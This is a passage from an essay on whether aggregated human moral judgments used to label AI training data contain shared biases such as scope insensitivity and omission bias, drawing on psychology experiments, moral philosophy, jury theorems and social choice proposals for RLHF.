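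The survey used contingent valuation, which puts a price on things that have no market by asking people what they would pay. Economists who defend the method replied that the questionnaire had also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, which makes all three numbers sound small. In a 1997 review of similar tests, Richard Carson argued that most of them did find people offering more money for more of a good, so the bird survey is an extreme case. Even when people offer more for a larger number, though, the increase can be far less than proportional.

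Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) ran a larger and cleaner test in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*. About 2,000 people read a request for Christmas presents for poor children at a kindergarten and said how much they would hypothetically give. Some read that there were 20 children and others that there were 200. The average pledge for 200 children was only 1.9 times the average for 20, and pledges varied so much that even this difference was not statistically significant.

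Other participants were given a technique called unit asking. They first said what they would give to the child or children in the appeal's photographs (one child for some people, five for others), and then what they would give to the whole group. Their average pledge was 3.2 times as high for 200 children as for 20. The difference was reliable, though a few very large pledges probably inflate the ratio. Valuing a small number of children first was enough to make group size count for more, even though nobody had compared 20 children with 200.

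Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge one option alone, and joint evaluation when they judge several together. Someone who reads only about 20 children can't easily tell whether 20 is a lot. The usual explanation is that they rely on their feelings, and a picture of one poor child affects them in much the same way whether 20 children need help or 200. Someone who sees both numbers can tell which is larger, and most people want their answers to be consistent. In earlier studies that Moche and colleagues review, people who saw a single person and a group together usually preferred to help the group.

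Comparing different numbers of lives helps people give more to save more lives, but it does much less to make the amounts proportional. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026), 25 people imagined being a British minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of twelve flood projects. They saw the whole range of numbers, and gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain, about £14,900 to save five and about £76,000 to save 10,812. The value per life therefore fell from £13,175 to about £7. The £100,000 limit can't explain the early part of this fall, because only two or three people spent the full amount on any of the smallest projects.

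The same people lay in a brain scanner while they read headlines about lives at risk. For British lives, activity fell in many regions as the number rose, and increased in none. For lives abroad, activity in several regions was low for one person, higher for moderate numbers and low again for more than 500. For potential losses of lottery credits, activity instead rose with the size of the loss. If people's labels reflected only these brain responses, larger disasters might get lower scores. But the amount they said they would spend rose with the number of lives, so something else must also shape explicit answers. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler advise caution about the spending results until studies with larger samples replicate them.

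### One child against several

A stronger claim is that concern falls as numbers rise. In *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014), Swedish students saw a photograph and description of either one poor child or two. Those shown one child were willing to give 37.7 kronor on average, and those shown two were willing to give 26.3. When other students gave real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

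In a later experiment, donations averaged 20.0 kronor for eight unrelated children. When the same eight were shown in one photograph and described as a family, the average rose to 32.1 kronor, about the same as the 31.8 given to a single child. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people feel most for a single individual or a group that they can see as a unit.

The effect did not reappear in the kindergarten study. People who directly chose an amount for the whole group gave about the same whether the appeal showed one child or five, and they gave no less for 200 children than for 20. There is therefore better evidence that people respond too weakly to numbers than that larger numbers make them give less.

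Västfjäll and colleagues also report one experiment as shares of people instead of averages. In it, 559 American students chose between two plans for a chemical leak. Under plan A, 60 or 40 people would die, and under plan B, 150 or none would, with equal probability in each case. About half chose B. When B's better outcome included the death of one named engineer, shown in a photograph, 34% chose B, although its expected deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. The share was 33% with two named engineers and 40% with three. Part of the drop may come from losing the chance of no deaths at all, which many students had found attractive. Adding one death still turned a roughly even split into a clear majority for plan A, which already had fewer expected deaths.

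### Which biases might cancel in a diverse crowd?

A bias cancels across cultures only if people from different places are biased in different directions. Home-country bias is the clearest candidate. The participants in the flood task, almost all British, gave an average of £36,035 to projects in Britain and £31,237 to projects abroad. Annotators in Nepal or Venezuela would presumably favour their own countries instead. Drawing annotators evenly from many countries would therefore remove much of this bias, but it would remain if most of them came from one country.

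Omission bias looks less likely to cancel, but the evidence is thin because the experiments described here all used American subjects. The nearest comparison between countries tested a related preference for indirect over direct harm. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021), Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an American experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. In one scenario, an official wants to stop a former drinker from getting the next liver transplant. The official can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper who wants to stop a parasite can poison either the animals that carry it or the parasite itself, and five species die out in both cases.

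The averages and test statistics that Ziano and colleagues report are enough to work out how many people gave each answer:

| Scenario and sample | Direct harm worse | Equal | Indirect harm worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, United States | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Transplant, Hong Kong | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| Zoo, United States | 43% | 39% | 17% |
| Zoo, Hong Kong | 52% | 28% | 20% |

Both samples are biased in the same direction, so mixing them would not remove the bias. The bias is somewhat stronger in Hong Kong, but those students were younger than the Americans and were taking a course that covered biases in judgment, so the difference may not be cultural. In three of the four rows, fewer than half of the people judged the direct harm worse. Theirs would still be the majority answer if everyone had to choose, because they outnumber the people who judged the opposite by at least two to one,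 and the indifferent people would split between the two answers.

Scope insensitivity appeared in the American, Swedish and British samples. None of these studies tests whether it is weaker elsewhere. If it is, including annotators from those places would reduce the bias in the aggregated labels, but cancelling it would require annotators who give too much weight to how many are affected.

The table below counts an answer as biased if it departs from equal concern for equal outcomes. The shares come from particular scenarios, and the same population might give different shares in others.

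| Bias | Average size | Share of people | Replication record | Effect on aggregated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an act worse than an equally harmful omission | $d$ = 0.45 to 0.47 | 65–68%; 34% when the actor was about to act | One preregistered replication, successful | Can flip a vote, even as a minority bias if the rest are indifferent |
| Preferring a more harmful omission to a less harmful act | 16-point bonus for inaction on a scale from −100 to 100 | 6% (train); 13% of comparisons (treatment); 23–80% (vaccine, depending on the risk) | Found repeatedly by one research group; Connolly and Reb dispute the vaccine evidence | Shifts a mean; flips a vote mainly when the harms are close |
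| Judging direct harm worse than indirect harm | $d$ = 0.24 to 0.55, by scenario and sample | 30–52%, with 7–20% the other way | Two successful replications, with weaker effects than the original | Shifts a mean; flips a forced choice if the rest are indifferent |
| Scope insensitivity | 1.9 times the money for 10 times the children | Not reported | Found in several countries; its size depends on the question | Distorts means of separate ratings; a direct vote usually favours the larger number |
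| Giving more to one child than to several | 43% more for one child than for two, in hypothetical gifts | Not reported | Did not reappear in the 2024 study | Shifts a mean, if it is real |
| Home-country bias | 15% more money for projects at home | Not reported | Agrees with earlier donation studies; sample of 25 | Shifts a mean; may partly cancel across nationalities |

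## When is a widely shared judgment a bias, and when is it a value?

Psychologists who study omission bias usually call an answer biased if it doesn't give equal concern to equal outcomes. That standard is itself a moral view, and many careful people reject it.

### Three targets

A developer might want labels to measure moral truth, meaning what is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Or they might want labels to measure what people would endorse on reflection, after learning the facts, comparing cases and working out which of their judgments fit their principles. They might also just want to measure what people say now.

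Suppose an annotator refuses a vaccine that kills 7 children in 10,000 and saves 10. If the labels are meant to measure what people say now, her label is correct unless she misread the question. If they are meant to measure what she would endorse on reflection, it is correct only if she would stand by it after thinking it over. If they are meant to measure moral truth, her reflection doesn't determine whether the label is correct, because a person can reflect for years and still be wrong.

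The same label, given for the same reason, can be an error for one person and not for another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked managers to judge an employee who had failed to mail a package on time. Liberal and conservative managers alike were harsher when the mistake had severe consequences. When the liberals had to consider how they would have reacted to mild consequences, they reduced the punishment. The conservatives thought it proper to punish according to results. If labels are meant to capture what people endorse on reflection, only the liberals' first labels contained an error.

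Judging labels by what people say now requires no moral theory. It also makes shared moral bias impossible by definition, since the majority sets the standard. But people's answers depend on how the question is asked. Surveys by the economist Maureen Cropper and colleagues implied that people are indifferent between saving one life today and saving 45 lives in a hundred years. When the psychologist Shane Frederick asked more directly, most people said that one death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. A developer who wants to know what people say about future lives has to choose between these answers on some basis other than the labels.

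### The case for calling the asymmetry a mistake

Consequentialists hold that only results make an act right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, they believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and their opponents almost universally disagree. If consequentialists are right about this, nobody who accepts letting a patient die can object to killing the patient in the same circumstances, and our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles ought to cause an outcry.

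Jonathan Baron, who co-wrote the vaccine study, explains why people see a difference where he thinks there is none. In ordinary life, people who actively harm others usually mean to, and their acts make the harm more or less certain. Someone who fails to rescue a drowning stranger may not want him dead, and another person may still jump in. "Harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions" is therefore a good rule of thumb. People learn it, forget the reasons for it, and keep applying it when intention and outcome are the same on both sides. If Baron is right, the intuition would feel just as strong even if the distinction had no moral importance, so its strength is poor evidence that the distinction matters.

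The same explanation might cover much more of everyday morality. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2005) claims that moral rules of thumb are pervasive and produce errors, and that we can identify those errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. He was answering more than twenty replies to an earlier article, where he had applied the idea to omissions, punishment, risk regulation and cloning.

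One example in that article concerned airbags. The psychologists Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of one had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the other had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. Over two-thirds chose the car with the 2% risk. When the researchers left out the deadly airbag and offered a risk of 2% or 1.01%, people chose the lower risk. Sunstein argued that people were applying a sound rule, "punish betrayals of trust", to an object that can't betray anyone. Koehler and Gershoff replied that the choice wasn't necessarily a mistake. A safety device that kills its owner also damages trust and makes other people feel less safe, they said, so accepting some extra risk to avoid it could be reasonable.

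Several other replies questioned Sunstein's standard for calling a judgment an error. He relied on what he called weak consequentialism, the view that consequences matter, other things being equal. Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, pointed out that this view can be read two ways. If it means only that results count for something, refusing the vaccine is no mistake, because a person can care about results and care even more about not killing. If it means that results often outweigh a ban on killing, refusing may be a mistake, but the other side denies that premise. Barbara Fried asked how anyone could tell a moral shortcut from a moral principle. Someone guessing how many words on a page end in "-ing" wants the right number, so any shortcut is clearly a means to it. But someone who says that a company must never knowingly sell a product that will kill ten people may be using a shortcut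 to saving lives, or may hold the rule as a principle.

I think these objections succeed against the claim of neutrality, but they do less damage to Baron, who never claimed it. He argued in his reply that a moral standard can't rest on intuition or consensus, because then it could never correct them. He tells people who disagree with his utilitarianism that if they care about consequences, these rules of thumb will give them worse ones. That is hard to dispute, but it gives people who also care about other things no reason to call their own answers errors.

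### The case that doing harm is worse

The philosopher Philippa Foot described two rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people from a rising tide when you hear of one person in danger elsewhere, whom you leave to die. In the second, that person is trapped on the road, and you can reach the five only by driving over them. In both cases one person dies, five live, and you want nobody dead. Most people approve of the first rescue and are appalled by the second. Baron's explanation doesn't easily explain away this intuition, because the usual differences in malice and certainty are missing. A consequentialist has to say that driving over the trapped person is right.

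Defenders of the distinction have tried to explain why it matters. Warren Quinn argued that if what may be done to people depended only on interests, a person's body would not really belong to him, since anyone could use it up whenever that did more good. Frances Kamm argued that someone you kill loses a life he would have had without you, while someone you fail to save loses only a life he could have had with your help.

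Kamm's account fits one of Ritov and Baron's own results well. Most subjects tolerated a higher risk when the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway. A simple aversion to causing death by acting doesn't explain this change, since the vaccine still caused deaths. On Kamm's account, the objection to giving the vaccine is much weaker in this case because the children would have died without it. At least some subjects may have been responding to a distinction that philosophers defend, rather than misapplying a rule about acts.

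The defence also has problems, the first being that philosophers don't agree on what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, asks how we can judge whether the distinction matters before we are clear what it is, and examines several rival analyses. For Foot, you do harm if you start or sustain the sequence of events that leads to it. For Jonathan Bennett, roughly, you do harm if most of the other ways you could have moved would have avoided it, and he doubted that such a distinction mattered morally. Jeff McMahan worked on cases in which someone removes a barrier to harm. A boy who pulls his finger out of a leaking dike seems to let the town flood. If he instead seals the leak properly and removes the seal a year later, he seems to flood the town himself. Annotators who judge whether a doctor may switch off a ventilator face the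 same difficulty in telling doing from allowing, usually without noticing it.

Giving extra weight to the harms we do also creates a problem of scale. Ordinary acts, such as driving to the shops, have unforeseeable effects for centuries, and some of those effects will be harms. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good has no special significance to match that of doing harm. If so, unforeseeable benefits would not offset equally large harms, and the safest course seems to be to stay at home. Few people accept that conclusion, so anyone who defends the extra weight needs some way to limit which harms receive it.

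Even a successful defence of the distinction would not justify every answer in the experiments. Most defenders allow that saving enough lives can outweigh the objection to killing, but the distinction doesn't determine how many are enough. A defender might accept refusing a vaccine that kills 9 to save 10 and still condemn refusing one that kills 1 to save 10.

### Should the numbers count?

Scope insensitivity also seems to have a philosophical defender. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He asks for whom the death of the five would be worse, since each of them would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer the loss of five lives.

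The standard reply, developed by Kamm and others, has three steps. David's death is as bad as the death of one stranger. The deaths of two strangers are worse than the death of one of them. So the deaths of two strangers are worse than David's, and the same reasoning applies to five. Taurek would reject the first step, because he denies that there is an impartial point of view from which to rank the deaths of different people. The usual view seems to me much more plausible, mainly because a coin toss gives no weight to the second, third, fourth and fifth strangers. But if Taurek were right, a crowd that reliably picks the larger group would be biased.

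Taurek's view still wouldn't justify the pattern in the experiments. He wrote about people who compete for the same drug. In the flood study by Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, each project had its own budget, so saving one group took nothing from another. Participants gave £13,175 to a one-person project. At that rate, five separate one-person projects would have received about £65,900, more than four times what participants gave to a single project for five people. Taurek insists that each person's loss matters in its own right, which is, if anything, a reason to give the £65,900.

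### Mirrored frames and the injured deer

The flood calculation suggests that we can find errors without settling who is right about ethics, by checking whether people's answers stay the same after a change they themselves would call irrelevant. Mirrored frames can be used to check this for action and inaction. They are two versions of one dilemma with the same possible outcomes, but doing nothing leads to a different outcome in each.

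Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use the example of a driver who accidentally hits a deer. The deer is badly injured and in pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the other, the friend is about to kill it and will do so unless the driver objects.

| Situation | The driver does nothing | The driver intervenes |
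|---|---|---|
| The friend waits for the driver's word | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |
| The friend will go ahead unless stopped | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |

Someone who thinks the deer is better off dead should give the word in the first version and keep quiet in the second. Someone who thinks killing it is wrong should keep quiet in the first and object in the second. A person who does nothing in both versions leaves the deer alive once and lets it die once, and so doesn't show a stable preference about what happens to it. Following an earlier study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, Lee and colleagues count only inaction in both versions as omission bias. Eight language models responded this way in 6% to 55% of such dilemmas. Intervening in both versions counts as the opposite bias, towards action.

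The previous section treated omission bias as a handicap that people give to acting, and the same idea shows what the test measures. Let $V$ be how much better the driver thinks a quick death is than continued suffering, with a negative $V$ if the driver thinks it worse. Let $w$ be the handicap on intervening. The driver gives the word if $V > w$ and stops the friend if $-V > w$. So the driver does nothing in both versions when

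$$|V| \le w$$

Only a driver who is exactly indifferent about the deer could refuse twice when there is no handicap, but if the handicap is large, even a driver with strong views about the deer might refuse twice.

A crowd can fail the test even if nobody sees both versions. Suppose 70% of annotators do nothing when the friend waits, and 60% of a similar group do nothing when the friend is about to act. If everyone had a stable preference about the outcome, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so people who would do nothing in both versions must outnumber people who would intervene in both by 30 percentage points. A developer with only the first set of labels would conclude that most people want the deer left alive, while one with only the second set would conclude that most want it dead. Adding annotators to either set would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

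A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results, can reply that the test assumes what it needs to prove. The driver who refuses twice has a stable preference not to decide whether an animal lives or dies. On this view, $w$ in the inequality above is a value rather than a handicap. The driver may also think that stopping a friend who has made up his mind is a different kind of act from asking him to kill. Lee and colleagues grant part of this, noting that their measure does not imply that action or inaction is morally better.

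I find the reply logically good, but it works better for a passer-by than for the driver who hit this deer. The driver caused the injury that will go on hurting, so letting the deer suffer is not like leaving a stranger's misfortune alone. Woollard and colleagues mention a dispute about this kind of case, in which people allow themselves to have done harm. The philosopher Nathan Hanna argues that attempts to separate such cases from merely allowing harm tend to make them equivalent to doing harm. The driver can't avoid responsibility here by staying silent.

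A double refusal shows that the label carries little information about the outcome, which is useful to know if a system is supposed to learn about outcomes, but it doesn't show that the annotator made a moral mistake.

### Putting cases side by side, and explaining the cause

Some judgments change when people see two cases together. Sunstein imagined two companies with ten million customers each. One knows its product will kill ten of them, and the other knows its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. He predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish the first company more. One in a million times ten million is ten, so the companies have done the same thing. Anyone who punished them differently would probably want to revise one of the punishments after seeing this, whatever their moral theory.

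Scope insensitivity does badly on this test, because it usually shrinks when people see the numbers together, and the preference for one child over several, if it exists, usually reverses. The tendency to judge acts more harshly than omissions does much better. Most of Spranca and colleagues' students showed it even when they saw both endings of the tennis story. Baron observed the same thing in his reply to Sunstein, but concluded from it that reflection is not enough to expose a bias.

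In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) defend the preference for a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate over one described as having a 10% mortality rate. The two rates are equivalent, but a doctor may choose the hopeful description because the alternatives are bad, in which case the patient learns something from the wording. This is a fair point about conversations with doctors, but it is much less convincing for annotation tasks, where the person who wrote the question often chose the wording arbitrarily.

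The remaining test is to tell people what caused their judgment and see whether they take it back. David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann recommended a standard of this kind in their reply to Sunstein, in which a judgment is an error if the person who made it would call the influence on it irrational. The liberal managers failed by that standard. This approach is attractive because nobody has to choose a moral theory for the annotator.

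A retracted judgment is easier to interpret than one people refuse to retract. Jonathan Haidt reported interviewing several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos, such as safe, consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. He had never heard anyone admit they were mistaken after they understood that no child could result. Instead, they looked for another reason for their judgment. If people often reason to defend their intuitions in this way, they may defend a bias as stubbornly as a principle.

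But sometimes people refuse to retract a judgment because they understand the choice and still stand by it. Ilana Ritov, Baron's co-author on the vaccine study, described people who won't cause the extinction of one species to save five others. They know that acting would have better results and deliberately prefer not to act. Although she and Baron did the most to establish omission bias in vaccination, Ritov suggested treating such consciously held rules separately from mental shortcuts.

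### Which patterns survive

Pure wording effects fail even these modest tests, and so does most scope insensitivity. People who show them contradict either themselves or a comparison they accept as soon as they see it, and Taurek's argument doesn't justify their judgments. The preference for indirect harm probably fails too. In Ziano and colleagues' transplant scenario, lowering one man's score and raising everyone else's are both acts, with the same aim and the same effect on the ranking, so anyone who finds the first worse can't appeal to the distinction between doing and allowing.

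The judgment that a harmful act is worse than an equally harmful omission remains contested. People still hold it after comparing cases, they give reasons for it, and serious philosophers defend those reasons. Refusing to kill some people to save a larger number is also contested, but it gets harder to defend as the gap in deaths widens. Some people who refuse vaccines would probably change their minds after comparing cases and others would not, but a count of refusals doesn't separate the two groups.

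A developer can therefore treat scope insensitivity as an error on fairly weak assumptions, but can't do the same for omission bias. Dentella and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. They argue that staying on course is not neutral and that correcting a bias requires choosing what the right answer is. A developer who adjusts the labels so that the car turns has decided that the three lives outweigh the objection to killing the one, and the annotators may never have agreed to that.

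## Can a crowd be wise about moral questions?

A developer who disagrees with most annotators about a moral question might defer to them because there are so many of them. Political philosophers known as epistemic democrats defend majority rule on similar grounds, holding that democracy is valuable partly because majorities tend to find the right answers. Many rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

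The philosopher Hawthorne applies this reasoning to public policy. He argues that a large electorate is extremely likely to pick the better of two proposals if its members do slightly better than chance on average and vote on their own judgment instead of with a faction. The same argument looks promising for moral labels because it doesn't require annotators to be wise. Someone who knew nothing about a question would be right half the time by guessing, so a little moral experience might seem enough to put the average annotator above one half.

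The argument requires that the question have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems in *Jury Theorems*. The argument also requires that people are competent on the question and that they make mistakes for separate reasons.

### Are most people right about the disputed question?

Nobody has an answer key for moral questions, so Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, estimate voters' reliability from the vote itself. In a large group of independent voters, the share who choose the correct option is close to each voter's chance of being right. If 60% choose one option and 40% the other, that chance must be about 0.6 or about 0.4. In the vaccine example, where 70% of annotators refuse, the annotators are either about 70% or about 30% reliable on this question,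 and we can't determine which from the vote alone.

People who think well of their fellow citizens will assume the higher figure, and a larger majority will make them more confident. But Goodin and Estlund also describe majorities that deserve suspicion. If 90% of voters take one side of a racially charged question, and 90% of voters are white, the result may reflect the voters' race rather than the truth. Another of their examples is the US Senate's nearly unanimous Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military force in Vietnam. The most likely explanation is that the senators all relied on President Johnson's false account.

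Swiss votes on women's suffrage provide a rougher test. In 1959, Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in federal elections, and about two thirds said no. In 1971, about two thirds said yes. Both electorates were so large that, according to the jury theorem, their majorities should almost certainly have been right, yet they gave opposite answers. Unless the right answer changed in twelve years, at least one majority was wrong. We can conclude this without trusting today's majority about which one it was.

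Past societies accepted terrible treatment of slaves, women, children, religious dissidents and many others. In a philosophy thesis on the importance of the far future, Beckstead (2013) argues that these errors were widespread, correlated and biased in one direction, so people could not have escaped them by considering more cases of the same kind. He infers that we probably make similar errors now, even where we feel sure. Philosophers would not be a safe replacement for the crowd, since Aristotle endorsed slavery and Kant defended atrocious opinions about women.

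Beckstead agrees that we should expect less moral error today because we have facts that people in the past lacked, but he still expects a lot. Like Haidt, he thinks that people often look for reasons after reaching a moral judgment, so a new fact may only change the reasons they give. People also fail to learn facts that are easy to find. He notes that Americans typically believed about 20% of the federal budget went to foreign aid, when the true figure was below 1%.

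The historical record shows that competence can fall below one half on a whole class of questions while most people feel no doubt. It doesn't show that people are usually wrong about morality. Slavery and women's suffrage are famous partly because majorities got them wrong, and historians have less reason to record the questions that nearly everyone gets right, such as whether to rob a neighbour. Many of the mistaken majorities also excluded the people who stood to lose.

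### When everyone errs for the same reason

In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that the classical theorem's conclusion is implausible. If 100,000 independent voters were each right 51% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than once in seven billion votes. Real democracies are not that reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the mismatch to the theorem's assumption that voters are independent.

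Voters can lack independence even if they never meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that separately asks many economists whether a recession is coming. If the economists all use the same misleading data about banks, most of them will be wrong. The same would happen if they all accepted a mistaken theory, or if the weather gave them all headaches.

The solution is to describe each question together with everything that influences all the voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this whole package the problem. Once the problem is fixed, only private influences still vary, so the votes are independent. Each problem has its own competence $p$, the probability that a voter gets it right. As the crowd grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on every problem with $p$ above one half and almost certain to be wrong on every problem with $p$ below it. Its overall accuracy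 therefore approaches

$$\Pr\left(p > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left(p = \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As a crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the share of easy problems plus half the share of borderline ones. If 80% of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, a very large crowd will be right about 80% of the time, and adding voters won't change that.

Dietrich and Spiekermann still conclude that larger groups do better, provided easy problems are common enough. Specifically, a competence of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ must be at least as probable as a competence of $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. Without that condition, a crowd can do worse than a single member. Suppose each voter's competence is 0.99 on half of all problems and 0.49 on the other half. One voter is right 74% of the time, but a huge crowd is right only on the easy half, or 50%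 of the time.

If the right answer is the one with fewer deaths, a vaccine that kills 1 child for every 10 it saves was an easy problem for the subjects in Ritov and Baron's experiments, and a vaccine that kills 9 for every 10 was a difficult one. A larger crowd would be more reliable on the easy problem and less reliable on the difficult one.

Some causes of moral judgment probably affect nearly every annotator. Because humans share an evolutionary history, they share much of their emotional reaction to hurting someone. People who speak the same language share its distinctions, such as the one English makes between killing and letting die. Everyone who answers the same survey question reads the same wording.

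A developer can vary some of these causes. If different annotators see different wordings, they no longer share the influence of a single wording, and the effects may cancel out. Hiring speakers of several languages may do the same for vocabulary. But all the annotators will still share human emotions.

That need not be a problem if the emotions are evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish common causes that carry evidence from those that don't. A fingerprint and a headache may influence all the jurors just as much, but only the fingerprint has anything to do with guilt. A defender of crowds' moral judgments can say that horror at killing is like the fingerprint, because it evolved among people who had to live together and reflects something that matters. A critic can reply, much as Baron does, that people would feel the same horror even if killing were no worse than letting die. Both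 sides can explain why the annotators agree, so the annotators' agreement doesn't settle the argument.

Seeing other people's answers can change moral judgments as well as numerical estimates. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users decide who is at fault. Some participants then saw what share of the forum agreed with them, but none of the arguments. They changed sides or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw no verdicts. The same information strengthened other judgments.

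### Moral intuitions as noisy data

A majority vote treats each question separately. Beckstead proposes using many judgments at once, treating moral intuitions as measurements that contain error. A scientist with imperfect measurements looks for a fairly simple curve that passes close to most of the points, because a curve through every point would also fit the errors. In ethics, the points are intuitions about cases and principles, and the curves are moral theories.

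On this approach, a single counterexample rarely refutes a good theory. Suppose the other evidence makes a theory 90% likely, so the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. Then someone finds a case where the theory conflicts with an intuition, and intuitions of that kind are right 60% of the time. The intuition is 1.5 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true (0.6 divided by 0.4), so the odds fall to 6 to 1 and the theory is still about 86% likely.

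Ten conflicting intuitions with independent errors would reduce the probability to about 13.5%. But if all ten concern versions of the same case, and the same cause makes them all right or all wrong, the last nine add no evidence and the probability stays at 86%. Beckstead therefore gives more weight to a pattern across different kinds of cases than to one kind of counterexample, however many versions of it there are.

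The method fails when the errors form a broad pattern. Beckstead compares biased intuitions to a compass that someone has reset to waver around the wrong direction, so that further readings never reveal where north is. If people judge harmful acts too harshly in medicine, traffic and war, collecting varied cases won't expose the error, because it appears in all of them. A preference for simple theories doesn't help either, since "harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions" is a simple rule that fits the data well.

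In such situations, Beckstead advises relying more on prior beliefs, including background theories, basic hunches and views about what makes a theory good. He thinks people who value simplicity might then move towards consequentialism, but he acknowledges that philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity is a good guide in ethics. A developer following this advice has to supplement the labels with someone's moral or philosophical judgment, which trusting the crowd was supposed to avoid.

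### What a more varied crowd can fix

Defenders of the crowd can answer that a more diverse crowd would share fewer errors. This is a good answer when the bias is in favour of one's own group. Annotators from many countries would offset one another's preference for projects at home, and a Swiss electorate that included women might well have voted differently on women's suffrage in 1959.

Diversity works less well against omission bias, since the related preference for indirect harm appeared in both Hong Kong and the United States. It also can't correct a bias against those who can't give labels, such as animals, small children and people not yet born. Beckstead notes that neglecting future generations benefits people alive now and harms people who can't defend themselves, much as earlier prejudices benefited those in power.

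### Principles instead of cases

People might also judge principles well even when they misjudge cases. The majority view can differ depending on whether people vote on principles or cases. For example, three annotators consider a vaccine whose effects are uncertain, and each thinks a doctor should give it only if the answers to two other questions are both yes.

| | Would it save lives overall? | Should doctors do whatever saves most lives? | Should the doctor give it? |
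|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each annotator is consistent. In *Collective Wisdom*, Christian List treats coherence and getting the facts right as separate challenges, and argues that an account of collective wisdom must address both. A developer who aggregates the principles here would give the vaccine, while one who aggregates the verdicts would withhold it.

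Aggregating principles is a promising response to scope insensitivity. Most people agree that saving more lives is better, even if their answers to separate questions barely reflect it. Aggregating principles does little to reduce omission bias, because many people also accept the general principle that killing is worse than letting die. Beckstead considers judgments about principles, too, less reliable than most people believe.

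In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried aggregating the reasons given in comments on 600 highly disputed posts from the kind of Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues used. A language model extracted claims from each comment, such as whether the person had caused harm and whether they had meant to, and scored how well the comment was argued. Software then found the set of claims that best fitted the better-argued comments and converted it into a verdict.

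The result differed from the forum's official verdict in 62% of cases. The official verdict comes from the highest-scored comment rather than a count of everyone's votes, so this figure doesn't measure how often reasoning and majority vote lead to different verdicts. The researchers also wrote the rules that produced the final verdicts. Under one of them, a person who causes harm intentionally is at fault even if they apologize afterward. Independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time, but they could share everyone else's moral biases. The method gives less influence to badly argued comments but more to whoever chooses the rules.

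### Fairness instead of accuracy

Some proposals to set AI values by vote don't need the crowd to be right. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used about 1.3 million people's choices in an online survey of self-driving car dilemmas to model people's preferences. They proposed settling new dilemmas by a simulated vote.

In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, should guide AI alignment. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they reasoned that people's disagreements aren't just errors about one true preference, so developers need a principled way to combine different views. Conitzer and colleagues call their version of RLHF "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that developers still rarely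 use social choice methods in RLHF.

But developers can't avoid using some voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, the standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

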